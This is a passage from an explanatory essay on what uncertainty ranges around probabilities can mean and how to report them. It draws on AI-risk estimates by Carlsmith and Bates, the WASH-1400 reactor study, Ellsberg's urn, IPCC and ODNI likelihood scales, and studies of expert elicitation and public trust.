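Karnofsky gives several reasons for combining different models, rather than relying on one chain of estimates, when it is time to act. One bad number can ruin a long chain. His example is Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, which had ten steps with probabilities of 50% to 80%. If just one of them should have been 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had missed a step that unlikely, the answer would be completely wrong. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems tend to combine several models and distrust any that disagrees wildly with the rest. He also asks readers to imagine a drunk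 person who has thought of a clever argument for jumping from a height. He thinks the person should notice that they are drunk and refuse to do anything so unusual, rather than try to estimate how much the drink has affected each step of the argument.

Karnofsky also acknowledges that cluster thinkers find it hard to explain their decisions, and that their respect for conventional opinion can make them accept conventional mistakes. Sequence thinking, which follows a chain of reasoning wherever it goes, produces more new ideas and a deeper understanding of a subject, and it lets other people find the errors. Karnofsky thinks the world needs more of it. He uses it to explore a question and usually switches to cluster thinking for the final choice. However, he lets a chain of reasoning decide when people have investigated each step so thoroughly that little doubt remains.

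Another limitation of cluster thinking for someone estimating the risk from AI is that it often produces a decision without a probability. A government could use it to choose between two safety rules, but an insurer needs a number to set a price. The cap on uncertain arguments is also a judgement, and a person who dislikes a conclusion can easily decide that the argument for it is too uncertain to count.

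Karnofsky warns that giving an uncertain argument little weight is different from giving its conclusion a low probability. A cluster thinker who distrusts Carlsmith's model should let it change her decisions less, but her distrust isn't evidence that AI is safe. She has to fall back on what she would have believed without the model, which could be a risk of 0.1% or 20%.

Calling a risk tiny is also an estimate, and it needs evidence. People often show that the published estimates are unreliable and then treat the risk as tiny without giving evidence for that. Scientists have such evidence for asteroids. Someone who thinks every published estimate of AI risk is worthless may reasonably refuse to give one, but they can't also claim to know that the risk is small.

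## What an uncertainty band around a probability can mean

After Carlsmith's talk in March 2022, audience members asked how sure he was of his estimate and how widely the people he respected disagreed. He answered that there can be something "a little weird" about error bars on a subjective credence. He said his own estimate was quite low in some moods and 40% or higher in others, while his reviewers' estimates ranged from very low to 70% or 80%.

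One of the two spreads measures how much a single person's answer changes with his mood, and the other measures how much several people's answers differ. Carlsmith could have held a steady opinion that all his reviewers rejected. Or he and his reviewers could all have averaged 10% over a year while each swung between 2% and 40% from week to week. The range in his report, from about 0.1% to about 40%, is a third kind of spread, which came from varying the model's inputs.

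Error bars are harder to interpret on a credence than on a measurement. When someone measures a table as 150 cm, give or take 1 cm, the table has a real length, and the bars show how far from it the measurement might be. A credence is how strongly a person believes something. If Carlsmith's credence was 10%, it isn't obvious what real quantity could lie between 2% and 40%.

An uncertainty band around a probability can mean at least five things. Suppose a report gives the chance of a disaster as 5%, with a band from 1% to 20%.

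| Reading | What the band means | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about a frequency | In repeated cases, the disaster probably happens between 1% and 20% of the time | The real rate is outside the band |
| Second-order distribution | Some unknown fact would change the probability, probably to a number in the band | The author gives the possible facts the wrong weights, or gives the wrong risk for each |
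| Imprecise credence | The evidence doesn't favour any one number in the band over the others | The evidence rules out part of the band, or allows numbers outside it |
| Resilience | After a stated amount of new evidence or thought, the author's estimate will probably still be in the band | The estimate moves further than that |
| Disagreement | The people who answered gave numbers from 1% to 20% | The author misreported the answers, or asked an unusual group and presented it as typical |

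### Uncertainty about a real frequency

A band around a frequency works like the band around the table's length. Suppose a power station's backup pump has failed to start twice in 400 tests. An engineer's best guess might be that it fails once in 200 tries. Because two failures is a small number, a standard calculation gives a wide 90% band, from about 1 in 700 to about 1 in 70. If thousands of further tests showed the pump failing once in 30 tries, the band would have missed the true rate. One miss is little evidence that the engineer's bands are too narrow, because a tenth of 90% bands should miss, but if half of them missed, she would be making them too narrow.

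*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk using "frequency" for how often something happens and "probability" for what a person knows about it, so an engineer can have a probability distribution over an unknown frequency. The full title of a later note, *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties* (Kaplan, 1993), includes the term "probability of frequency" for this.

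The best-known dispute over such bands concerned nuclear reactors. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, also called WASH-1400, was the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which examines how likely accidents are and what their consequences would be. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen used the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves to estimate how often serious accidents would happen, and put error bounds on the estimates.

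A group under the physicist Harold Lewis then reviewed the study for the commission and published its findings in 1978 (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). According to an NRC summary, the group couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds were, in general, greatly understated. The group also criticised Rasmussen's staff for evading some good objections, and thought the study so unclear that outside experts had trouble following its reasoning. Lewis repeated the main finding on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He said he had no reason to think the team had overstated or understated the risk, but he was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty, and he thought Rasmussen agreed.

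A reviewer can tell from the inputs that a band is too narrow without knowing whether its middle is too high or too low. Suppose an accident rate is the product of two numbers, and engineers know each only to within a factor of 10 in either direction. If the two errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 26 in either direction. A band that allowed for only a factor of 5 would be too narrow wherever its middle was.

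The nuclear industry's replies disagreed with Lewis more about the central estimate than about the uncertainty band. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which fits Lewis's description of them as "greatly understated". Another industry report, as described in *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), held that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily greatly. The 1981 paper also compared the study's predictions with the record of working reactors, a check that is possible only when there are events to count. The NRC said, in a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, that it no longer regarded the study's figure for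 the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable.

Nobody can rerun this century many times and count the AI catastrophes, so a band around Carlsmith's 5% can't express uncertainty about a measurable rate. A band around one of a model's inputs sometimes can. For example, a modeller could measure how often companies' safety tests miss a deliberately planted fault and put a band around that rate.

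### A distribution over probabilities

Even without a frequency, a person can assign probabilities to different probabilities. An inspector might think a dam has a 0.2% chance of failing if the rock underneath is sound and a 20% chance if it is cracked, and consider sound and cracked rock equally likely. She then has a second-order distribution with half its weight on 0.2% and half on 20%.

This makes sense because she can say what the two numbers depend on. Somebody who says only that the risk from AI is "probably between 1% and 20%" hasn't said what would settle where in that range it falls. It might be how hard a technical problem turns out to be, what governments do, or only which arguments that person will find convincing next year.

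If someone offers the inspector a ticket that pays £1 if the dam fails, she needs just one number to price it:

0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.1%

The ticket is worth 10.1 pence to her. It would be worth the same to a colleague who had studied the rock thoroughly and was sure that the risk was exactly 10.1%. Both should expect to be paid equally often, despite the spread in her estimate. Some people conclude that a probability of a probability is a pointless idea because it immediately reduces to a single number.

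They are right about a single ticket, but the spread matters when there is more than one dam. Suppose two dams stand on the same rock, and each fails or survives independently once the state of the rock is fixed. The inspector's chance that both fail is half of 0.2% squared plus half of 20% squared, which is 2.0%. Her colleague's is 10.1% squared, or 1.0%. Her estimate is about twice his, even though they agree on the chance that each dam fails. If the first dam failed, she would become almost certain that the rock was cracked and raise her estimate for the second to 19.8%, while he would stay at 10.1%.

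The spread also determines how much it is worth paying to find out more. Suppose a failure would cost $100 million, and strengthening the dam would cost $5 million and remove the risk. At 10.1% the expected loss is $10.1 million, so both of them would strengthen it. The inspector could instead drill into the rock first. Half the time she would find it sound, leave the dam alone and accept an expected loss of $0.2 million. The other half of the time she would spend the $5 million. Her average cost would fall from $5 million to $2.6 million, so she should pay up to $2.4 million to drill. Her colleague, who already knows what the drill would find, should pay nothing.

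### Ellsberg's problem

These replies all accept that the mean is enough to price a single bet. Many people's choices suggest that they don't accept even that.

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a black one to win £100. When yellow also wins in both bets, many of the same people prefer the bet on black or yellow to the one on red or yellow.

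No single credence in black fits both choices. Preferring red in the first case makes sense if black has less than a one-third chance. In the second case yellow wins either way, so the choice is again between red and black, and choosing black makes sense only if it has more than a one-third chance. These people seem to prefer bets with known odds, which are one third for red and two thirds for black or yellow. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

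Howard Raiffa, a specialist in decision-making, thought it was a mistake to prefer betting on red. Someone who could bet on either black or yellow could toss a coin to choose the colour. They would then win one third of the time whatever the mix in the urn, just as with red, so they have no reason to pay extra for red. This works less well when somebody else has fixed the colour, because a person who can bet only on black may reasonably wonder whether whoever filled the urn put in few black balls.

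Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, gives a government some reason to treat a badly understood 5% risk as worse than a well-understood one. It is less useful when every option is ambiguous. Officials who don't know the odds that a powerful AI system will cause a disaster often also don't know the odds that delaying it will lead to deaths that a medical discovery would have prevented. In that case, ambiguity aversion doesn't help them choose between releasing the system and delaying it.

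### Imprecise credences

Some philosophers and statisticians take Ellsberg's choices as a sign that a belief doesn't have to be one number. Somebody looking at the urn could have an imprecise credence in black, made up of every probability from zero to two thirds. This one state of belief leads to both choices if they judge each bet by the least favourable probability in the set. They choose red over black because red wins one third of the time and black might never win. They choose black or yellow over red or yellow because black or yellow wins two thirds of the time, while red or yellow might win only one third of the time.

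An imprecise credence can look the same in print as a second-order distribution, but it gives no weights to the probabilities in its range, so they can't be averaged as the dam inspector's two numbers could. If a ticket pays £1 when the event happens, someone with an imprecise credence from 1% to 40% will buy it for less than 1 penny and sell it for more than 40 pence. At prices in between, they may refuse to do either.

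This imprecise credence may be an honest response to thin evidence, and it is sometimes precise enough for a decision. The $2 billion safety rule in the earlier example was worth its cost at any risk above 0.4%, so a government with this credence could approve the rule without narrowing the range.

The main objection is that imprecise credences let people turn down free money. The philosopher Adam Elga gave an argument of this kind in 2010. Suppose a woman's credence that there is life under the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers her two bets, one straight after the other, and she knows that both are coming:

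- **First bet:** she loses £10 if there is life and wins £15 if there isn't.
- **Second bet:** she wins £15 if there is life and loses £10 if there isn't.

If she takes both bets, she gains £5 whatever scientists eventually find. But at 80% the first bet has an expected loss of £5, and at 10% the second has an expected loss of £7.50. Her credence therefore seems to allow her to refuse each bet and end up with nothing. Someone with a single credence couldn't justify refusing both, because the first bet is worth taking at any probability below 60% and the second at any probability above 40%, and every probability falls in at least one of those ranges.

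Defenders answer that she should choose between whole plans. Taking both bets is better than refusing both under every probability in her set, so she can rule out refusing both before she starts. Elga anticipates this reply. Once she has turned down the first bet, she is in the same position as someone who was never offered it, and that person is allowed to refuse the second. If she has to accept the second, her past refusal must matter even though it no longer affects what she can win.

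It probably does have to matter, which is a real drawback of the view. The drawback seems bearable, because people often keep to a plan simply because the plan as a whole was good. It is smaller for a regulator that makes many decisions under a written policy, because the policy can forbid refusing one sensible-looking trade and then its mirror image.

A more practical problem is that events rarely show an imprecise credence to be wrong. Finding life on Europa wouldn't count against "10% to 80%", and would count only slightly against "5% to 20%". Critics therefore have to argue about the evidence, and an author who wants to be safe can always widen the range until it is useless.

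### Resilience

Drilling would change the dam inspector's estimate a lot but wouldn't change her colleague's at all. Philosophers call this a difference in resilience. It is easiest to see when evidence arrives one piece at a time.

Suppose an engineer gives each of two rockets a 10% chance of failing on its next launch. One is a new design, and the other has flown about a thousand times. She can describe her uncertainty about each failure rate with a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion. It has two settings, a and b, which work roughly like counts of failures and successes. Its mean is a / (a + b). Each launch adds 1 to a if the rocket fails or 1 to b if it succeeds.

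For the new rocket she uses Beta(1, 9), and for the old one Beta(100, 900). After one more failure her estimates become:

new rocket: (1 + 1) / (1 + 9 + 1) = 2/11 = 18.2%

old rocket: (100 + 1) / (100 + 900 + 1) = 101/1001 = 10.1%

| | New rocket | Old rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the launch | 10% | 10% |
| 90% band for the failure rate | 0.6% to 28% | 8.5% to 11.6% |
| Estimate after a failure | 18.2% | 10.1% |
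| Estimate after a success | 9.1% | 10.0% |

A reader who sees only "10%" can't tell the two rockets apart. That doesn't matter for insuring a single launch, but it does for deciding whether to pay for ten test flights.

An estimate is resilient only to particular kinds of evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be very confident that the next toss has a 50% chance of landing heads. Further study of the coin will hardly change that estimate, but seeing the toss land will move it to 0 or 100%. A report that calls its estimate "robust" should therefore say what it is robust to, such as another year of research or a debate with critics.

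Carlsmith used the same word when he told his audience that his estimate wasn't very robust. The doubling of his estimate since 2021 also suggests this. The effect of his moods shows a slightly different problem, noisy judgement, since a bad mood isn't evidence about AI. He could have reduced the noise by averaging estimates made every morning for a month, but a new argument could have changed that average as much as it could change a single estimate.

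People can also make a forecast of their own future estimate come true by refusing to listen to anybody, so a steady 5% may reflect only stubbornness. The old rocket's 10% is steady because it is based on a thousand launches, and an author who reports a narrow band of this kind should be able to point to similar evidence.

### Disagreement among people

A band that shows disagreement is the easiest kind to produce and check. An author asks people for their estimates and reports the full range or the middle half of the answers. When Carlsmith said that his reviewers' estimates ranged from very low to 80%, he was reporting what they had told him, so he could have been wrong only by misremembering it.

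Readers can mistake a band showing the spread of reviewers' estimates for error bars on a measurement. More data usually narrows error bars, but asking more reviewers can only widen the full range of estimates or leave it unchanged. The spread also depends on who the reviewers were. A narrow band doesn't necessarily mean the estimates are accurate, since ten people who have all read the same report may give almost the same number, and may all be wrong for the same reason.

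We can turn disagreement into a second-order distribution by treating each respondent's answer as possibly correct. The resulting curve looks much like the engineer's curve for her rocket. But this step assumes that the truth is about as likely to match one respondent's answer as any other's, and that assumption needs a defence.

### The Bates essays

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, took this step in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay for a contest about AI risk. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave probabilities for six stages much like Carlsmith's, assuming someone had already invented advanced AI. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasters. For each one, Bates took one answer for each stage, possibly from different respondents, and multiplied the six probabilities.

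About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is below 3%, and summarised the community's best guess as about 1.6%. The summary used the geometric mean of odds, which gives a very different answer from an ordinary average. The dam inspector's two numbers show how it works. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

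odds of 0.2% = 0.002 / 0.998 = 0.0020

odds of 20% = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

The geometric mean of the two odds is the square root of their product, about 0.0224. Converting that back into a probability gives 0.0224 / 1.0224, or about 2.2%, compared with the simple mean of 10.1%.

For the dam, only the simple mean is the chance of failure. If there were 1,000 such dams, half of them on cracked rock, about 100 of the dams on cracked rock and one of the others would fail. An insurer who expected 2.2% of the 1,000 to fail would set aside money for 22 failures and have to pay for 101.

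The 1.6% fails the same test, because if 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. The simple mean of Bates's 5,000 products was 9.7%, which is the overall probability if the simulated worlds are equally likely.

Bates had borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has found signs of alien life. In that problem, the average is misleading. Suppose a coin toss decided whether there would be 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but half the time there would be none, so an empty sky would be no surprise. Several readers objected that the method doesn't carry over to AI, since a number of civilisations is a physical quantity and a risk is already a probability. The average number of civilisations doesn't tell us how likely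 it is that we are alone, but the average of the possible risks is the probability of a catastrophe.

The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine forecasts when several people answer the same question from much the same evidence. One commenter knew of two large tests in which it had beaten both the simple mean and the median, but recommended the simple mean for combining models whose assumptions can't all be true. Bates's language about which world we live in fits the second case. If the 42 respondents are instead giving noisy forecasts of a single risk, 1.6% may be a fair pooled estimate, but then it no longer follows that we probably live in a low-risk world.

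Mixing answers from different respondents also lowered the result. One reader imagined an optimist who gives each of six stages a 10% probability, for an overall probability of one in a million, and a pessimist who gives each stage 99%, for an overall probability of 94%. The simple mean of the two overall probabilities is 47%. If a simulation draws each stage's probability from either person at random, the average product is 2.6%, because nearly every run includes at least one of the optimist's low numbers. When another reader asked about this, Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers together. The table shows the results of applying different methods to the same survey.

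| How to get a single number | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask for the overall risk directly (geometric mean of odds) | 23.2% |
| Average the answers for each stage (geometric mean of odds), then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the simple mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply mixed answers, then take the simple mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
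| Multiply mixed answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Most of the fall from about 20% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of average, and most of the rest comes from the mixing. The result also depended on a few extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each stage, the final figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Bates told readers that the choice of average mattered less than the shape of the distribution, because a plan made for the average risk may suit none of the likely cases. The dam example supports part of this. If the risk is either tiny or very large, finding out which is worth a lot of money. But the survey can't show that AI is like the dam. One respondent might answer 50% to a question because she thinks everything will depend on a lucky accident in 2040, which no research done now could predict. Another might answer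 50% because he thinks the problem is either very easy or nearly impossible, and research could tell him which. Their answers look identical in the data. Bates measured disagreement, and treating it as uncertainty that research could resolve requires a further argument.

The essay later won a third prize in the contest that Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) launched in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, although Open Philanthropy said that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries. Bates's second essay for the same contest gives a better reason to lower the risk estimate. It used the survey differently, with a fixed average for each stage, so the method of averaging could not have caused the lower estimate.

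Bates changed the model by adding timing, which Carlsmith's stages lack, and treated the future as a race between a catastrophe and a lasting solution to the problem of controlling AI. The survey's median dates were 2054 to 2057 for the catastrophe and 2060 for the solution. In a model that used only these medians, the solution would always arrive too late, but about 20% of the respondents expected it first. When Bates ran thousands of simulations with dates from the survey, the solution sometimes came first, and the risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

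Including timing is sensible, and the second essay states the new model's assumptions clearly. One is that a solution arrives all at once and removes the risk completely, which Bates thought was probably unrealistic. The respondents may also have already considered future safety research when they gave their probabilities for the later stages. If so, the new model counts the effect of that research twice, and the true reduction is smaller.

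A band around the original 9.8% would not have revealed this problem if it came only from varying the six stage probabilities, because a modeller can try every plausible value for each stage without noticing that the model leaves out time. This is doubt about the model itself, like the chance that an argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues added to safety reports. An author who leaves such doubt out of the band should say so.

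## How to report a probability with its uncertainty

An author who has settled on a 10% chance of some disaster, and knows what kind of uncertainty surrounds that figure, still has to report both so that a stranger reading quickly will understand them. The table gives an example of each of five formats.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Best estimate with a labelled range | "10%. Our six reviewers gave answers from 3% to 25%." |
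| Separate statements of likelihood and confidence | "A disaster is very unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement, because nobody has tested the main safeguard." |
| Full distribution | "1% by 2030, 4% by 2035 and 10% by 2040." |
| Chance out of a large number, for very small risks | "1 in 2,000." |
| Expected movement | "10%. After next spring's safety tests, we expect to be at about 7% or about 16%." |

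An unlabelled range, as in "10% (3–25%)", could have any of the five meanings described in the last section. If the range shows disagreement among reviewers, saying so takes only a few more words and keeps readers from mistaking it for a margin of error.

A full distribution shows how likely each possible value is, while a range gives only two limits. For a one-off disaster, the most useful distribution is often over dates, because the disaster will have a date if it happens. For something that repeated trials could measure, such as how often a new rocket fails, an engineer can give percentiles. If her best guess is 10%, she might think there is a 5% chance that the true failure rate is below 2%, a 25% chance that it is below 5%, a 50% chance that it is below 9%, a 75% chance that it is below 14% and a 95% chance that it is below 23%. A customer who would refuse to fly on a rocket with a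 failure rate above 14% can then see that the engineer puts the chance of such a rate at one in four. She should also say that 10% is her mean, because her median is 9%.

Percentages work badly for very small risks, because 0.05% and 0.005% look much alike and a typist can easily lose a zero. "1 in 2,000" and "1 in 20,000" are harder to confuse. Several risks are easier to compare when the second number stays the same, as in "5 in 10,000" and "2 in 10,000", because the bigger risk then has the bigger number. For a one-off event, "1 in 2,000" may make readers wonder what the 2,000 things are. The author can explain that the disaster is about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of 2,000. Bookmakers' odds are easier to misread, because a 10% chance is 9 to 1 against, which a reader could take to mean 1 in 9.

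In a statement of expected movement, the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. Here they average to 10% if the author gives 16% a one-third chance and 7% a two-thirds chance. Readers can check the statement next spring, long before anyone knows whether the disaster will happen.

### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, distinguishes likelihood from confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines likelihood as the probability of an event or result. Confidence describes the quality and agreement of the evidence on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high", and readers shouldn't treat it as a probability.

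The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets similar rules for their analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203. The two organisations use many of the same words for likelihood but define them differently.

| Term | IPCC | ODNI |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC) or almost no chance (ODNI) | 0–1% | 1–5% |
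| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC) or roughly even chance (ODNI) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Virtually certain (IPCC) or almost certain (ODNI) | 99–100% | 95–99% |

A 15% risk is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale and "very unlikely" on ODNI's. Neither scale suits the smallest risks, because the IPCC's lowest term covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion, and ODNI has no term for anything below 1%.

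Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors who know enough give a full distribution or a range such as 90–95% instead of a verbal likelihood term. They also advise against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know", the same confusion that arises with "fifty-fifty". They say authors should give an event's probability only when their confidence in it is high or very high. Few people would claim that much confidence about an AI catastrophe, so an author who followed this rule would have to replace the 10% with something like "limited evidence, low agreement". That is honest, but it doesn't help a government that needs to know whether the risk is above 0.4%.

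ODNI lets analysts combine a likelihood with low confidence if they put the two in different sentences. It introduced this rule after readers had trouble with sentences containing both. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), which uses information up to April 2019, the rule didn't end the confusion. An earlier version of the directive required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the term. Agencies chose different criteria, and most reports seemed to end up at "moderate".

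The paper gives two invented examples. It makes sense to say "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence, but not "Sylvania almost certainly will invade" with low confidence, because nobody should be almost certain on poor evidence. Similarly, an author can sensibly give a risk of 10% with low confidence, but not a risk of 1 in a billion, because if the argument for such a tiny number is weak, the number should be larger.

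Even experts let a stated confidence level affect how they read a likelihood term. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists who had written for the IPCC. They gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence", which is a natural way to read the phrase.

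An author can avoid the word "confidence" by describing the evidence, such as "two laboratory studies and no field tests", and saying how far they expect new evidence to move the estimate. The word usually stands for these two things.

### How to ask for a range

To report a range, you first have to get one from an expert or estimate it yourself. The usual method is to ask for a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, with the limits far enough apart to have, say, an 80% chance of containing the true answer. Setting those limits is hard because few people can tell when they are 80% confident.

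Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a version with four steps:

1. What is the lowest value that is realistic?
2. What is the highest value that is realistic?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your limits?

The expert picks the limits first and rates them afterwards, so nobody has to aim at 80%. The researcher can then stretch or shrink each range to a common level of confidence. Suppose an ecologist guesses that a reef has 200 starfish, gives limits of 150 and 300, and is 60% confident in them. To get an 80% range, the researcher multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60:

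lower limit = 200 − 50 × 80/60 = 133

upper limit = 200 + 100 × 80/60 = 333

Stretching an interval to a higher confidence level is only a rough rule, and it can fail for small probabilities. If someone's best guess is 3%, with 50% confidence that the value lies between 1% and 10%, stretching the interval to 80% confidence gives a lower limit of −0.2%.

The four questions are part of a longer procedure called the IDEA protocol, which *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends to conservation scientists. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts look into the question and answer it alone, then see each other's answers and discuss the reasons for them. They answer again in private, and the organiser combines the second answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

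Having each person record an estimate privately before discussion matters most for the width of the range. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that IPCC authors write down their own assessments before any discussion. Otherwise, someone with an unusual worry may never mention it, leaving the group's range too narrow.

When experts estimate the probability of an event, the protocol asks only for a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. It doesn't ask how confident they are that the range contains the true value, as it does for a quantity such as a number of starfish. Leaving that question out seems right, because seeing whether a one-off event happens doesn't show whether its probability was in the range.

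### How often ranges contain the true answer

When people give ranges that they are 90% sure of, the true answer typically falls inside only about half the time. Knowing more about the subject doesn't necessarily help. In one comparison, information-technology (IT) professionals were as overconfident as students when both groups answered questions about the IT industry. The centres of the professionals' ranges were closer to the truth, but their ranges were narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

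The experts in the study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues did better. They were epidemiologists, public health specialists, ecologists and biologists, in three groups of 21, 24 and 34 people, and they predicted disease rates or numbers of sea creatures. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. In the two groups that allowed a comparison, the experts were less overconfident with four steps than with three, by 0.61 standard deviations. On this scale, called Cohen's *d*, 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But because the groups were small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.18, so the four-step method may help a lot or hardly at all.

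Other changes to the question may help a little. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people separately for a number with a 90% chance of being too low and one with a 90% chance of being too high, which modestly reduced overconfidence. David Budescu and Ning Du found in 2007 that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. People may not adjust the width enough when the requested level changes, so a 70% range may be safer to ask for.

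Some people recommend asking for the lower and upper limits before the best guess, to stop people from fixing on one number and drawing a tight range around it. The order seems to matter less than they hoped. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tried both orders in three experiments with 550 people. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in most of their tests, and the order didn't change how well calibrated the ranges were.

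Combining several people's ranges is more promising. Park and Budescu reanalysed earlier data and found that several simple ways of doing this reduced overconfidence. Suppose three people give ranges of 10 to 20, 15 to 30 and 28 to 40, and the answer is 25. Only the second range contains it. Averaging the lower limits and the upper limits gives a range of 17.7 to 30, which also contains the answer and is no wider than the average of the three. Averaging works here because one person was too low and another too high. It wouldn't have helped if all three had been too low.

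All these tests need questions whose answers can be checked. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested the protocol by randomly dividing 76 people into eight groups and asking them about 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The researchers could then compare the judgements with what happened. Estimates of the risk of human extinction can't be tested this way, because extinction can't happen more than once and nobody would be left to check the estimates.

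A single outcome can't show whether the range around a disaster's probability was too narrow, but readers can test an author's ranges on related questions. Someone who models AI risk could give 80% ranges for next year's scores on twenty safety tests, and readers could count how many scores fell inside. If only ten did, readers should expect the author's other ranges to be too narrow too, though they wouldn't know by how much.

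### How readers understand likelihood words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put numbers on its likelihood terms. The volunteers' numbers differed significantly from the official definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them.

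*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reported results from 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Readers generally took the IPCC's verbal probability terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so calling a catastrophe "very unlikely" may make it sound much more likely than it should. Printing the numerical range next to the term brought readers closer to the official meaning.

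In a later proposal to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) recommended always giving the term and its range together, and letting authors narrow the range when the evidence allowed. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, for example, an author with better evidence could write "Likely (65%–75%)". This seems a good rule for any report that has to express probabilities in words. It prevents anyone who reads the numbers from confusing the IPCC's "very unlikely" with ODNI's, and readers who ignore them lose nothing.

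### Whether ranges reduce trust

Authors sometimes leave out a range because they fear that admitting doubt will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

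In the first experiment, one group read only that about 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. A second group also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperatures. The table shows the effects of each kind of uncertainty statement across all four online experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone.

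| Effect on readers | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range reduced trust only a little, much less than the vague sentence did. Keeping the best estimate also helped. In the third experiment, "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but the same range without a best estimate reduced it by about half a point out of seven. So did "116,000 (±99,000)", although it gives the same information as the first version. The plus-or-minus format made no significant difference in the fourth experiment, so its effect in the third may have been chance.

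These numbers described the present, and people might react differently to a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) therefore used figures from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence significantly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

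In one study, 2,309 people in the UK saw either the previous week's daily deaths or a forecast for the next week, which was 591 with a range from 371 to 1,081. Adding the range didn't significantly change trust in either figure. But it also didn't make either figure seem more uncertain, so some readers may have trusted the number just as much because they ignored the range.

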